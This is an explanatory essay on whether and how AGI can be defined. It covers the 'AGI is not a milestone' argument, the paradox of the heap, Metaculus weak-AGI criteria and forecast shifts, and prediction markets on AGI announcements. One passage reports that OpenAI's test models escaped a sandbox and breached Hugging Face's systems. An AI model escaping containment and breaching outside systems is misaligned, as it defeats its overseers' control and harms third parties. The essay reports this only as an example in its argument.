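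The society also stated that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

If no test can settle the matter, perhaps the question is a bad one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then at Princeton University, argued this in 2025 in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, which their newsletter now carries under its new name, AI as Normal Technology. OpenAI had just released o3, a model that some commentators called a kind of AGI, and sceptics were replying that nobody agreed on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this reply missed the point, because people should not need a definition to notice something as momentous as AGI is supposed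 to be. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project:

1. A milestone like the bomb is observable, so that nobody can doubt it has happened, and it has immediate effects.
2. No level of AI capability is observable in this way, because no level has a special significance that the one just below it lacks.
3. No level of AI capability has immediate effects, because the effects depend on use, and use spreads slowly.
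4. So when a company declares that it has built AGI, businesses, developers and governments have no reason to act on the declaration.

To support the claim about observability, they imagine a system built like o3 but much more competent. It can find any web page it needs and run any code, so when asked to play chess, it downloads a chess engine and beats everybody. It would arguably meet definitions based on outperforming people at a wide variety of tasks. Yet it could not acquire a skill from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real jobs. Two informed people could therefore observe it at length and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

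Narayanan and Kapoor base their claim about effects on history. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to change the economy, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments had to make new rules. Growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year, but was remarkable for how long it lasted. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, since hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI models and the knowledge spreads quickly between countries. On catastrophe, they argue that people confuse a system's capabilities with its power, which depends on what people allow it to control.

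Some writers conclude that AGI can be identified only in retrospect. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but they have to define it by properties of the system, and the same system may have large or small effects depending on the environment people build around it.

### Objections to each step

Requiring a milestone to have immediate effects on the world is too strict, as the Manhattan Project itself illustrates. In December 1942, its scientists achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Only people with the right instruments could detect it, and almost nobody outside the project knew about it for years. But it was a milestone by any ordinary standard, and the project acted on it by building much larger reactors. An event can therefore call for action well before it changes the world. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the physicists knew exactly which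 event they were waiting for, whereas nobody waiting for AGI does.

The claim about observability holds up well for "AGI" but not for narrower capabilities. OpenAI's internal safety framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to Business Standard, a model reaches it when it can find unknown vulnerabilities and build working attacks on well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI says that Astra is the first model to cross this threshold, and it has restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. OpenAI therefore defined a capability level, tested for it and acted on the result. That it did so without relying on the term "AGI" supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion, even though the example weakens one of their premises.

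Huang's announcement was an accidental test of the claim about effects. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% when American markets reopened after the holiday weekend. Companies with close financial ties to OpenAI did better, including CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and rose 15%. The analyst Gil Luria attributed these gains to OpenAI having the best model for the first time in about a year. Investors could care about that whether or not the model was AGI.

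The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that interest rates are a better indicator. Faster growth should raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. Higher rates also reduce the present value of future profits, so the arrival of real AGI could lower Nvidia's share price. Halperin cited a paper by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which found that yields on long-term Treasury bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average after major model releases and stayed lower for weeks. He took this to suggest that investors had been disappointed.

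But market prices reflect what investors expect, and most investors may not have believed Huang. Their indifference shows that the declaration carried little information, not how quickly a system that everyone accepted as AGI would change the economy.

A better objection to the claim about effects is that harm can come before widespread adoption. In July 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The breach didn't depend on customers adopting the models. It was very far from the critical point that Narayanan and Kapoor deny, at which people could no longer keep control. But it shows that their history of slow adoption, which is about economic benefits, is a poor guide to accidents and attacks.

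Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), when they launched a research organisation called STABL. They now place it on a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow this down. Many AI company leaders accept the transformation and ignore the bottlenecks, while people who want technology to fit existing institutions do the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For example, they agree that clinical trials would delay AI-designed drugs, and ask how to make drug testing faster.

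Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. But they also plan frequent tests to get early warning of one capability, recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. An early warning is useful only if someone might act on it before the effects arrive, so Kapoor and colleagues are giving recursive self-improvement much the role that the 2025 essay rejected for AGI.

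Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, advises people who use "AGI" to predict that everything will change at some point to name the milestone they expect to cause the change and explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research and AI as adaptable as humans. This is good advice, but it reduces the vagueness without removing it. If people still choose the research questions or approve the budget, someone will ask whether the research is "fully" automated.

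### Heaps and borderline cases

A term can be useful without having a sharp boundary, and philosophers have long studied how. Their standard example is the paradox of the heap, which tradition credits to Eubulides, a Greek logician of the fourth century BC:

1. Ten thousand grains of sand, piled up, make a heap.
2. Taking one grain away from a heap always leaves a heap.
3. So a single grain is a heap.

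If removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then removing 9,999 grains from a heap of 10,000 leaves a heap of one grain. The same reasoning works for AGI. Imagine 10,000 tasks that people can do, and a series of systems, each able to do one task fewer than the one before. If a system that can do all 10,000 is an AGI, and one task never makes the difference, then a system that can do only one task is also an AGI. The reasoning is just as persuasive in reverse. If a system that can do one task is not an AGI, and gaining one task never turns a system into an AGI, then a system that can do all 10,000 is not an AGI either. These conclusions contradict each other, so one task must sometimes make the difference, even though it sounds natural to say that it never does.

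Timothy Williamson holds that a heap begins at some exact number of grains, but that nobody can know the number. Another well-known answer, which Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, considers all the reasonable ways of making a vague word exact. A statement is true if it is true on every one of them, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Each exact version has a grain that makes the difference, but it is a different grain on different versions, so nobody can point to one grain as the threshold.

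The bars for weak AGI and AGI can serve as the exact versions. A pocket calculator fails all of them, so "a pocket calculator is an AGI" is false. A system that could do everything any person can do would pass all of them. Astra passes the Emerging bar and the one in the *Nature* commentary, but fails the educated-adult standard and the one in OpenAI's Charter. On Fine's account, "Astra is an AGI" is neither true nor false, and the dispute can't end until people agree to drop some of the bars.

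People can also set a threshold when they need one. Many countries let people vote from the age of 18, although a person's judgement doesn't change in any important way on that birthday. "Adult" is still a useful word, and the law works better with a fixed age than with a separate decision about each teenager. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no capability level stands out naturally, it could still make sense to pick one for a particular purpose.

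AGI is harder to define than a heap in one respect, because whether sand makes a heap depends mainly on how much there is, while a definition of AGI by combined features depends on several things at once. The philosopher William Alston described this kind of vagueness, in which a word goes with a cluster of features and nobody has settled which of them, or how many, a thing must have. His example was religion. Belief in supernatural beings, rituals, prayer and a moral code are all typical, but some traditions that people call religions lack one or more of them. Similarly, a system with superhuman reasoning and no lasting memory has one typical feature of AGI to an extreme degree and another hardly at all, so it can't be placed on a single line from narrow to general.

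### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, has compared AGI with the destination of a drive to the San Francisco Bay Area. People setting out from New York don't need an exact boundary to agree on which way to go and that they are not there yet. Near the end, they may start to argue about whether some outlying town counts. They disagree more because they are getting close, and it would be silly to conclude that the Bay Area doesn't exist or that they were never heading anywhere.

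This is a good answer to people who infer from the quarrel over Astra that "AGI" never meant anything. It also explains Brockman's disappointment, since he had expected a moment that everyone would recognise, and a vague boundary doesn't provide one. Sam Altman had come to a similar view by 2024. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that he said that year he no longer thought of AGI as "a moment in time".

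Huxiu draws the opposite conclusion from the same dispute, arguing that it would have disappeared if AI had really crossed the threshold, so its size proves that AGI has not arrived. The dispute would plausibly disappear for systems far beyond the threshold, just as nobody in the middle of San Francisco argues about whether they are in the Bay Area. But a system just past the threshold would cause as much argument as one just short of it.

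The comparison with a driver also has limits that favour the sceptics. Disagreement increases near a vague boundary, but disagreement alone doesn't show that a boundary is near. People were already arguing about GPT-3 in 2020, Gato in 2022 and o3 in 2025. Either the vague region around the threshold is very wide, or some of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by AGI. A driver also has a map and a single road to follow, whereas AI systems develop unevenly across abilities. They could spend years at the edge of what people call AGI, surpassing humans in one ability after another, without ever reaching the even, human-like range of abilities that people used to picture.

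### Who moved the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the threshold. According to Musser, the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people after each advance, such as victories at chess and Go, to keep the two apart, but the leading companies are now trying to erase the distinction.

Dropping a test for general intelligence isn't always moving the goalposts. Many people once believed that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it in 1997 and could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. People had changed their minds about what chess requires while keeping the same idea of general intelligence. Moving the goalposts means setting a bar, seeing a system clear it, and then demanding more for the same concept.

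Forrester says that Marcus contributed to the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but then shifted the debate to the ten tasks in his bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. However, Marcus and Brundage agreed on the tasks at the end of 2024, almost a year before the definition came out and well before Astra. Marcus did not change either standard afterwards, and Astra also falls short of the definition because it lacks lasting memory. Forrester is right that some of the tasks are extremely hard, but they were just as hard when Marcus chose them.

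The threshold for AGI can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Roytburg presents the ten tasks as things a well-educated adult can do, but one of them is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any such adult could do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, consciousness, or a soul. A reader who uses the term that way will sincerely see Astra as nowhere near AGI, while Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models.

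ARC Prize is a harder case, because it has already replaced its benchmark twice and is planning a fourth version, which looks like moving the goalposts. Its defence is that each benchmark measures the remaining gap between AI and ARC Prize's definition of AGI, and that it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. Chollet had also said in late 2024 that the process would end when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard is fixed, although nobody can tell in advance how many benchmarks it will take to reach it. The defence will be weaker if ARC-AGI-4 concentrates on inventing new concepts, as Bauschard reports it will, because if most people can't do the tasks, failing them is not evidence of a gap between AI and people.

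OpenAI has never rewritten its Charter, whose definition of AGI still requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete business workflows with many steps. Brockman's "we're there" therefore makes sense only under a lower threshold than the one his company published. Huang first used a threshold that Fridman had supplied, and later used none. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned in 2025 that AI companies would have enormous incentives to declare some system AGI, because investors had paid for that promise. Marcus also has an interest, because he has bet on the outcome, but he has written down what would make him lose.

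Forrester also deserves credit, because it published its criteria in August 2025, 13 months before applying them to Astra, and did not change them. But its first stage, "competent AGI", sets a low bar and is inconsistent with its general definition of AGI. The definition requires software that acts autonomously across domains, while the first stage requires a system to be effective only "within a specific domain under close supervision". A system can therefore reach the first stage without meeting the definition. Forrester also concedes that what Astra learns is lost at the end of the run.

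### Whether "proto-AGI" helps

A term for borderline systems seems useful. Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI" because the public evidence didn't support calling it "AGI", but calling it "hype" would have ignored a real change in what AI systems could do. The label lets people decline to say whether a borderline system is AGI, a yes-or-no question that has no answer on Fine's account.

But the label adds a second vague boundary. People now have to ask when an ordinary model becomes a proto-AGI as well as when a proto-AGI becomes an AGI, and the paradox of the heap applies to both questions. People have also used the word for very different systems. Readers applied it to Gato, which needed a recording of an expert's run to know what to do, and Bauschard applied it to Astra, which works out the rules of unfamiliar games by itself.

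Fine's approach could make "proto-AGI" exact by defining it as any system that passes some of the reasonable bars for AGI but not all of them. Anyone who accepted a list of bars could then check whether a system qualified. But the category would be very broad. It would include the chatbots of 2023, since they reached the Emerging level. It would also include a future system that did every office job better than people but never made a Nobel-calibre discovery, if the list included a bar that required one. The definition would mark the borderline zone exactly but give almost no information about where in the zone a system is.

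A list of what is missing, like the one Bauschard gave for Astra, is more informative than a label because testers can look for progress on each item, and the items could arrive years apart. Bauschard also argues that the missing items matter less for schools than people think, because a system can undermine the assumptions behind schooling before it meets every definition of AGI. A teacher deciding whether to keep setting take-home essays needs to know whether Astra can write them, which doesn't depend on whether people call it AGI.

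## Forecasting questions about weak AGI

A forecasting site has to decide whether a system counts as an AGI, because it has to score its forecasters. On Metaculus, each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle it. Forecasters spread their probability over possible dates, and the site combines their entries into a community forecast. The median of that forecast is the date by which the forecasters collectively give the event a 50% chance of having happened.

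Anthony Aguirre's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, question 3479 on Metaculus, opened on 18 January 2020 and had about 1,700 forecasters by late October 2025. Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the site and later wrote *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that puts weak AGI at the average human level. He wanted narrower estimates than the surveys of the time offered. In one survey, half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth did not expect even odds until 2100 or later.

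The Metaculus question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. Its text defined "an artificial general intelligence", with an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than in a companion question about human–machine parity. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces a later version that replaces "AGI" with "weakly general AI". Both versions list the same four criteria word for word, so the early forecasts of "AGI" on this question were forecasts of what Metaculus now calls weak AGI.

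### What question 3479 requires

A single software system must be able to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize"
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading, such as the Winogrande data set
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American university admissions test, from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the exam pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
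- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play

Aguirre described these tasks as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", which overestimates the typical human. By definition, three quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile, and *Montezuma's Revenge* is a notoriously hard game.

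The system must also be unified, integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or to report its progress and identify objects while it plays. Aguirre wanted to exclude systems "cobbled together" from specialised parts, like the dispatcher with its four specialists, and said he was not really asking for introspection. A language model in a harness would presumably meet this requirement, since the model that plays the game can also talk about it.

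The question resolves if somebody demonstrates a system that meets the criteria, or if developers make a "confident credible statement" that their existing system can meet them. If people dispute the result, Aguirre and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. The resolution date is then the first day on which the system and its capabilities were publicly described, so a panel could decide in 2028 that weakly general AI arrived in 2026.

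All four criteria have to hold at once, which makes the combination much harder to settle than any one of them.

### The Turing test

The first criterion refers to a prize that no longer exists. In 1991 the American businessman Hugh Loebner began sponsoring a yearly contest in which judges exchanged typed messages with programs and people. The most convincing program won a bronze medal each year. The silver medal was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in a text conversation, and nobody had won it when the contest stopped after 2019.

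The best-known evidence on this criterion is a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona.

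The result is ambiguous even before considering the detailed criteria. If the imitation had been perfect, judges could only have guessed, and they would have been fooled 50% of the time. At 73%, they were detecting a real difference but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. A judge who learned the pattern could have reversed every answer and been right about 73% of the time.

Metaculus' administrators have read the criterion as calling for an adversarial test, and this reading is the main reason the criterion is still contested. In an adversarial test, the judges try to expose the machine by asking difficult questions chosen to favour the human participants. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges were students or online volunteers who made small talk. Their five-minute conversations are weak evidence of how a model would perform in an hour with an experienced interrogator who knows how language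 models fail.

Late-2026 models are much better than GPT-4.5, so they might pass even with a tougher judge. But they would also need to hide the things they do better than people, such as translating a paragraph into Hungarian in two seconds. The criterion therefore measures impersonation as well as conversation. AI companies generally train their assistants to admit to being AI, so they have little reason to build an entry for this test and some reason not to.

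### The Winograd test and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such sentences as an alternative to the Turing test. Programs learned to exploit statistical clues in the original small collection, so in 2019 researchers built Winogrande, with about 44,000 problems filtered to remove many of those clues. People score about 94% on it.

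Machines passed 90% on Winogrande in 2021, when Unicorn, a network that the Allen Institute for AI had trained further on common-sense questions, reached 91.3%. Unicorn could not hold a conversation, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which could, scored 87.5% in 2023. For a time, one system met the Winograd criterion while a different one came closest on the Turing test, the situation the unity clause addresses. Today's leading models should clear 90% comfortably. This is the least contested of the four criteria, although Winogrande's questions have been online for seven years and may have appeared in training data.

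The SAT criterion looks even easier. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, the 89th percentile. Aguirre's text gives 600 as the 75th percentile for 2016. GPT-4 did not take the exam in the required form, because OpenAI supplied the questions as text and added images only where a question needed them. Current models can read a photographed page, and models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad will not find school algebra difficult.

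Read literally, Aguirre's limit of fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data now excludes almost every system that anyone would propose, regardless of what it can do. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, which contains many old SAT papers and a lot of preparation material, so no developer could credibly state that its training data included fewer than ten. The limit made sense in 2020 as a protection against memorising, and Aguirre allowed training on any other mathematics problems that were arguably distinct from SAT exams.

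Testers also cannot easily get around this by using new exams, because the criterion specifies a "circa-2015-2020" exam and the SAT has since moved from paper to an adaptive digital format. Forecasters who expect the question to resolve in the next few years must be assuming that the panel will overlook the date range or accept a new exam in the old style.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* (1984), the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid. The player scores no points in the first room until they have climbed down ladders, jumped to a rope, got past a rolling skull and picked up a key. A program that learns by trial and error from its score therefore has almost nothing to learn from, and DeepMind's 2015 Atari-playing network scored zero.

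OpenAI made a large advance in 2018 by rewarding a program for reaching situations that it found unfamiliar. The best version found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally all of them, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI made a system that’s better at Montezuma’s Revenge than humans*. But a standard training run used about two billion frames of play. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is

100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames

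so OpenAI's program had roughly ninety times the experience that Aguirre allows, or more than a year of continuous play. DeepMind's Agent57 later beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, after tens of billions of frames.

These programs were specialists that could not have discussed an SAT problem. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay about OpenAI's browser-using agent Operator, nevertheless described the weak-AGI question as resolved "in spirit" since 2020, citing GPT-3 and Agent57. Those are two different systems, and the question tests generality by requiring one system to meet all the criteria. The essay argues more convincingly that by 2025 a general agent could try a strategy in an unfamiliar platform game, notice a mistake and take advice, and that poor vision limited it more than any inability to learn.

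In September 2026 Joey Krug, an investor who co-founded the prediction market Augur, ran GPT-6 Astra on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The run included pauses, and Krug himself had doubts about it. Pauses matter because the skull in the game normally keeps rolling while the player thinks. The question's wording is "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play, which can be taken to mean 21.6 million frames however long the model thinks between them, so pauses would be allowed. Someone who takes "real-time" to describe the conditions of play would reject a paused run, since a person with unlimited time between frames would also find the game much easier.

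Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results make it plausible that it can learn such a game in far less than 100 hours, but the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to move. Astra's training text also surely included some of the maps and walkthroughs of the pyramid that players have published for decades. The criterion asks for learning "based on just visual inputs and standard controls", but it is unclear whether this rules out knowledge from such text or only access to the game's internal data.

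Question 3479 was open in late October 2025 and seems to have stayed open since. Brockman's and Huang's claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived did not meet its terms, which require a demonstration of the four abilities or a credible statement that one system has them all. OpenAI could probably produce most of the evidence in a week, but it would gain very little from proving that its model is weakly general.

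### The stronger question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), question 5121, opened that August with a higher bar. It also requires one unified system. The criteria, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces in part, differ from those of the weaker question as follows:

| | Weakly general AI (3479) | General AI (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Loebner-silver Turing test | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
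| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a Winograd test, 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% average on exam questions from many subjects |
| Other skills | All 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* | Interview-level programming problems, and assembly of a model car by robot |
| Who could do it | "Typical college-educated human" | "At least some humans" |

The model car is a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 racing car, or something equivalent. To assemble it, the system has to direct suitable robot hardware and follow instructions written for people. Language models passed the exam criterion in 2024, when OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% on the questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The administrators judge that a single well-designed demonstration is enough for the Turing test, so the car may well be the criterion people are waiting for.

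This makes 5121 a poor guide to the arrival of AGI for anyone who, like Morris and colleagues, leaves physical tasks out of the definition. An AI that could do every office job but could not handle small screws would not resolve the question. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the opposite concern. Its creator worried that a rigid model, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could still meet all the criteria. The price stood at 76% for "yes", but only seven people had traded, using play money, and the market resolves by whether the creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI, so the 76% is little more than a few people's opinion.

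### How the forecasts moved

| Date of forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or earlier | 12 November 2027 | |
| By February 2025 | | 4 April 2030 |
| By July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | |
| By August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | |
| Late October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| December 2025 | | May 2033 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |

The Metaculus median for the weaker question was once even earlier. According to Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, it was 18 October 2025 when that market opened. When that date arrived, the median was two years away.

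Models improved throughout 2025, yet in the ten weeks or so after August the weak-AGI median moved six months later, and over most of the year the median for general AI moved three years later. Some of this needs no bad news at all. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters put 25% of their probability on weakly general AI arriving before 28 December 2025 and 75% on its arriving before 9 May 2030. Suppose that December passes, nothing has happened and nobody has learned anything else. The forecasters must then take the first 25% away and stretch the remaining 75% to fill the whole. The new median is the date that had 62.5% of the old forecast before it:

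25% + (75% ÷ 2) = 62.5%

That point lies between the old median of 2 May 2027 and 9 May 2030, so it probably falls in 2028. The median would have moved a year or more just because time had passed. The rule that backdates the resolution only partly offsets this effect, by letting a panel choose a day in the past.

The combination of criteria is another reason, because the question can't resolve until the last criterion is met. Better mathematics and prose, which accounted for much of the visible progress in 2025, don't bring the date closer if the bottleneck is a video game. A separate Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, requires success in under 30 minutes of play. Its median was 27 July 2025 in a forecast from 2024 and later 29 April 2026. With only about 60 forecasters, a few people changing their minds could account for the shift.

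Different interpretations of the question's wording can also move the forecast. Suppose forecasters expect a lenient panel to resolve the question by 2028 and a strict one not before 2035. If they give the lenient panel a 55% chance, their median falls by 2028. If they give it a 45% chance, the median jumps to 2035 or later, even though nothing about AI has changed except their guess about how the three panelists will vote. A change in how the administrators interpret "Turing test" could have the same effect.

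The forecasters' stated reasons do little to help choose among these explanations. Metaculus lets users propose and vote on "key factors" behind a forecast. In October 2025, one of the most popular factors on the weaker question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, marked as making weak AGI come *earlier*, though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Another was an AI enrolling at a Viennese arts university.

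The forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In late October 2025, Metaculus users expected the first superintelligent AI to arrive 32.8 months after weak AGI. Adding that gap to the weak-AGI median gives July 2030, three years before the median for general AI, which must be able to build a model Ferrari. Users therefore seemed to expect superintelligence well before general AI. Medians from different questions can't strictly be added, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with 1,800 for general AI. Still, anyone who quotes one of these dates as "the Metaculus forecast for AGI" is choosing among conflicting forecasts.

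### Betting on an announcement

Prediction markets let people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a rough probability. The largest ones mostly avoid defining AGI and instead base payouts on what a company says. In Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, prices in early April 2026 implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Despite its title, the market pays out if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", with OpenAI as the source for checking the announcement.

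Building AGI and announcing it are different events. A company might build AGI and avoid the word because of the legal or political consequences, or use the word for marketing without having built it. The Information reported that traders on the two biggest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, while Manifold's traders gave AGI itself about even odds of arriving before 2036. Together with Solflare's 44% before 2030, these prices suggest that quite a few traders expected an announcement some years before AGI itself, although the prices come from different sites and dates.

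Brockman's remarks at Astra's launch tested these rules. Traders who had bet on "yes" could say that OpenAI's president had announced AGI at an official OpenAI event. The evidence for "no" was stronger, because Brockman had offered only a personal opinion and, as Goldstuck points out in *AI is now superior to humans*, OpenAI's launch page does not declare Astra to be AGI.

Betting continued after the remarks. On 7 September, after Huang had made his own declaration, Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) still reported what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027. Huang runs Nvidia, so his statement could not have settled a market about OpenAI.

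Sites settle disputed outcomes differently. At Kalshi, a staff member with good judgement decides, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket uses a more complicated procedure in which holders of a cryptocurrency vote. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "prevented from fulfilling his duties", where it is unclear whether being stuck in a lift for half an hour would count. With thousands of markets, some payouts will depend on edge cases like this.

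Metaculus also had an announcement question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, which resolved "no". Forecasters had given it a 1% chance in late October 2025. The same question about 2026 would have been much harder to resolve, because someone would have had to decide whether a statement by a company's president counts as the company's claim when he qualifies it with "for me personally".

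Manifold's markets often depend on their creators' judgement. Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* used the Charter's definition of AGI and defined "hinting" as taking actions that OpenAI would otherwise reserve for having achieved it. Its creator promised not to trade because the judgement would be subjective. The market on weak AGI by the end of 2025 left the decision to agreement among "industry experts". One trader refused to bet, saying such experts are biased. Another bet "no" because of the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement and the unity clause.

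### Two descriptions of full automation

Researchers also give inconsistent dates, even when they have nothing to win. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and released the results in January 2024. The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It reached 50% in 2116 for "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

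An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, doing every task is harder. Yet respondents expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years later than every task. They were told in both cases to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so slow adoption should not explain the gap.

The preceding questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date, people asked about occupations considered particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract. AI Impacts had found a similar gap in earlier surveys, so it was not limited to one year.

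The figures are out of date because the researchers answered in late 2023, before the first reasoning models. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began publishing in November 2025, repeatedly asks experts about specific developments. One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems that includes Navier–Stokes. The typical expert gave roughly a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040, and this happened within a year.

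That miss fits a wider pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, as did Todd, by his own account, in his 2025 forecasts. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

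Todd's period covers much of the time when the Metaculus medians for general AI were moving later. That doesn't prove the medians wrong, because Todd scored forecasts of what AI can do, while the Metaculus questions also depend on someone assembling a car, running a suitable Turing test and persuading the judges. A forecaster could have badly underestimated AI and still be right that nobody will meet all the requirements before 2033.

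### Narrower milestones

A forecast date for AGI is hard to use without knowing which definition it refers to. *Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several forecasts. Elon Musk says AGI will come by the end of 2026, Demis Hassabis gives about 50% by 2030, the forecasting group Samotsvety about 28% by 2030, and the Metaculus community 50% by 2033. Hassabis wants AI that can ask the questions a great scientist would, while the Metaculus question includes a test of assembling a model car, so the dates differ because of definitions as well as expectations.

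Some forecasters therefore predict one capability at a time. METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete are popular because anyone can extend the trend and check the prediction some months later. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, built its forecast around a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Its forecasters chose that milestone because they expect automated coding to speed up AI research, whether or not the system could pass a Turing test or play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

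Game questions on Metaculus also isolate a single ability. Such narrow milestones are easier to judge, but fewer people forecast them. In autumn 2025 forecasters expected an AI agent to win the puzzle game *Portal 2* on its first run by May 2029, and the middle half of the forecast ran from April 2027 to October 2032. Their median for a system that reaches the main ending of *The Talos Principle* without being told that this is the goal was July 2036, but only seven people had answered that question.

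Narrow questions can also be worded unclearly. One Manifold market is about whether continual learning will be achieved in 2026. Under its criteria, the model should remember facts or skills learned over a long period "like a human". When a trader posted a benchmark as possible evidence, another was confused about how it could show that the condition had been met. The phrase "like a human" raises the problem of the human baseline even in a question about one ability.

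## AGI definitions in contracts, laws and policy

A definition of AGI in a contract or law has to meet conditions that the writer of a research paper can ignore, because bad wording can cost billions of dollars or send someone to prison. Someone must be able to check whether a system meets the definition, at a reasonable cost and in time to act. People with money at stake must not be able to meet or avoid the definition with a simple trick. It must also cover the systems the rule is meant for, and only those.

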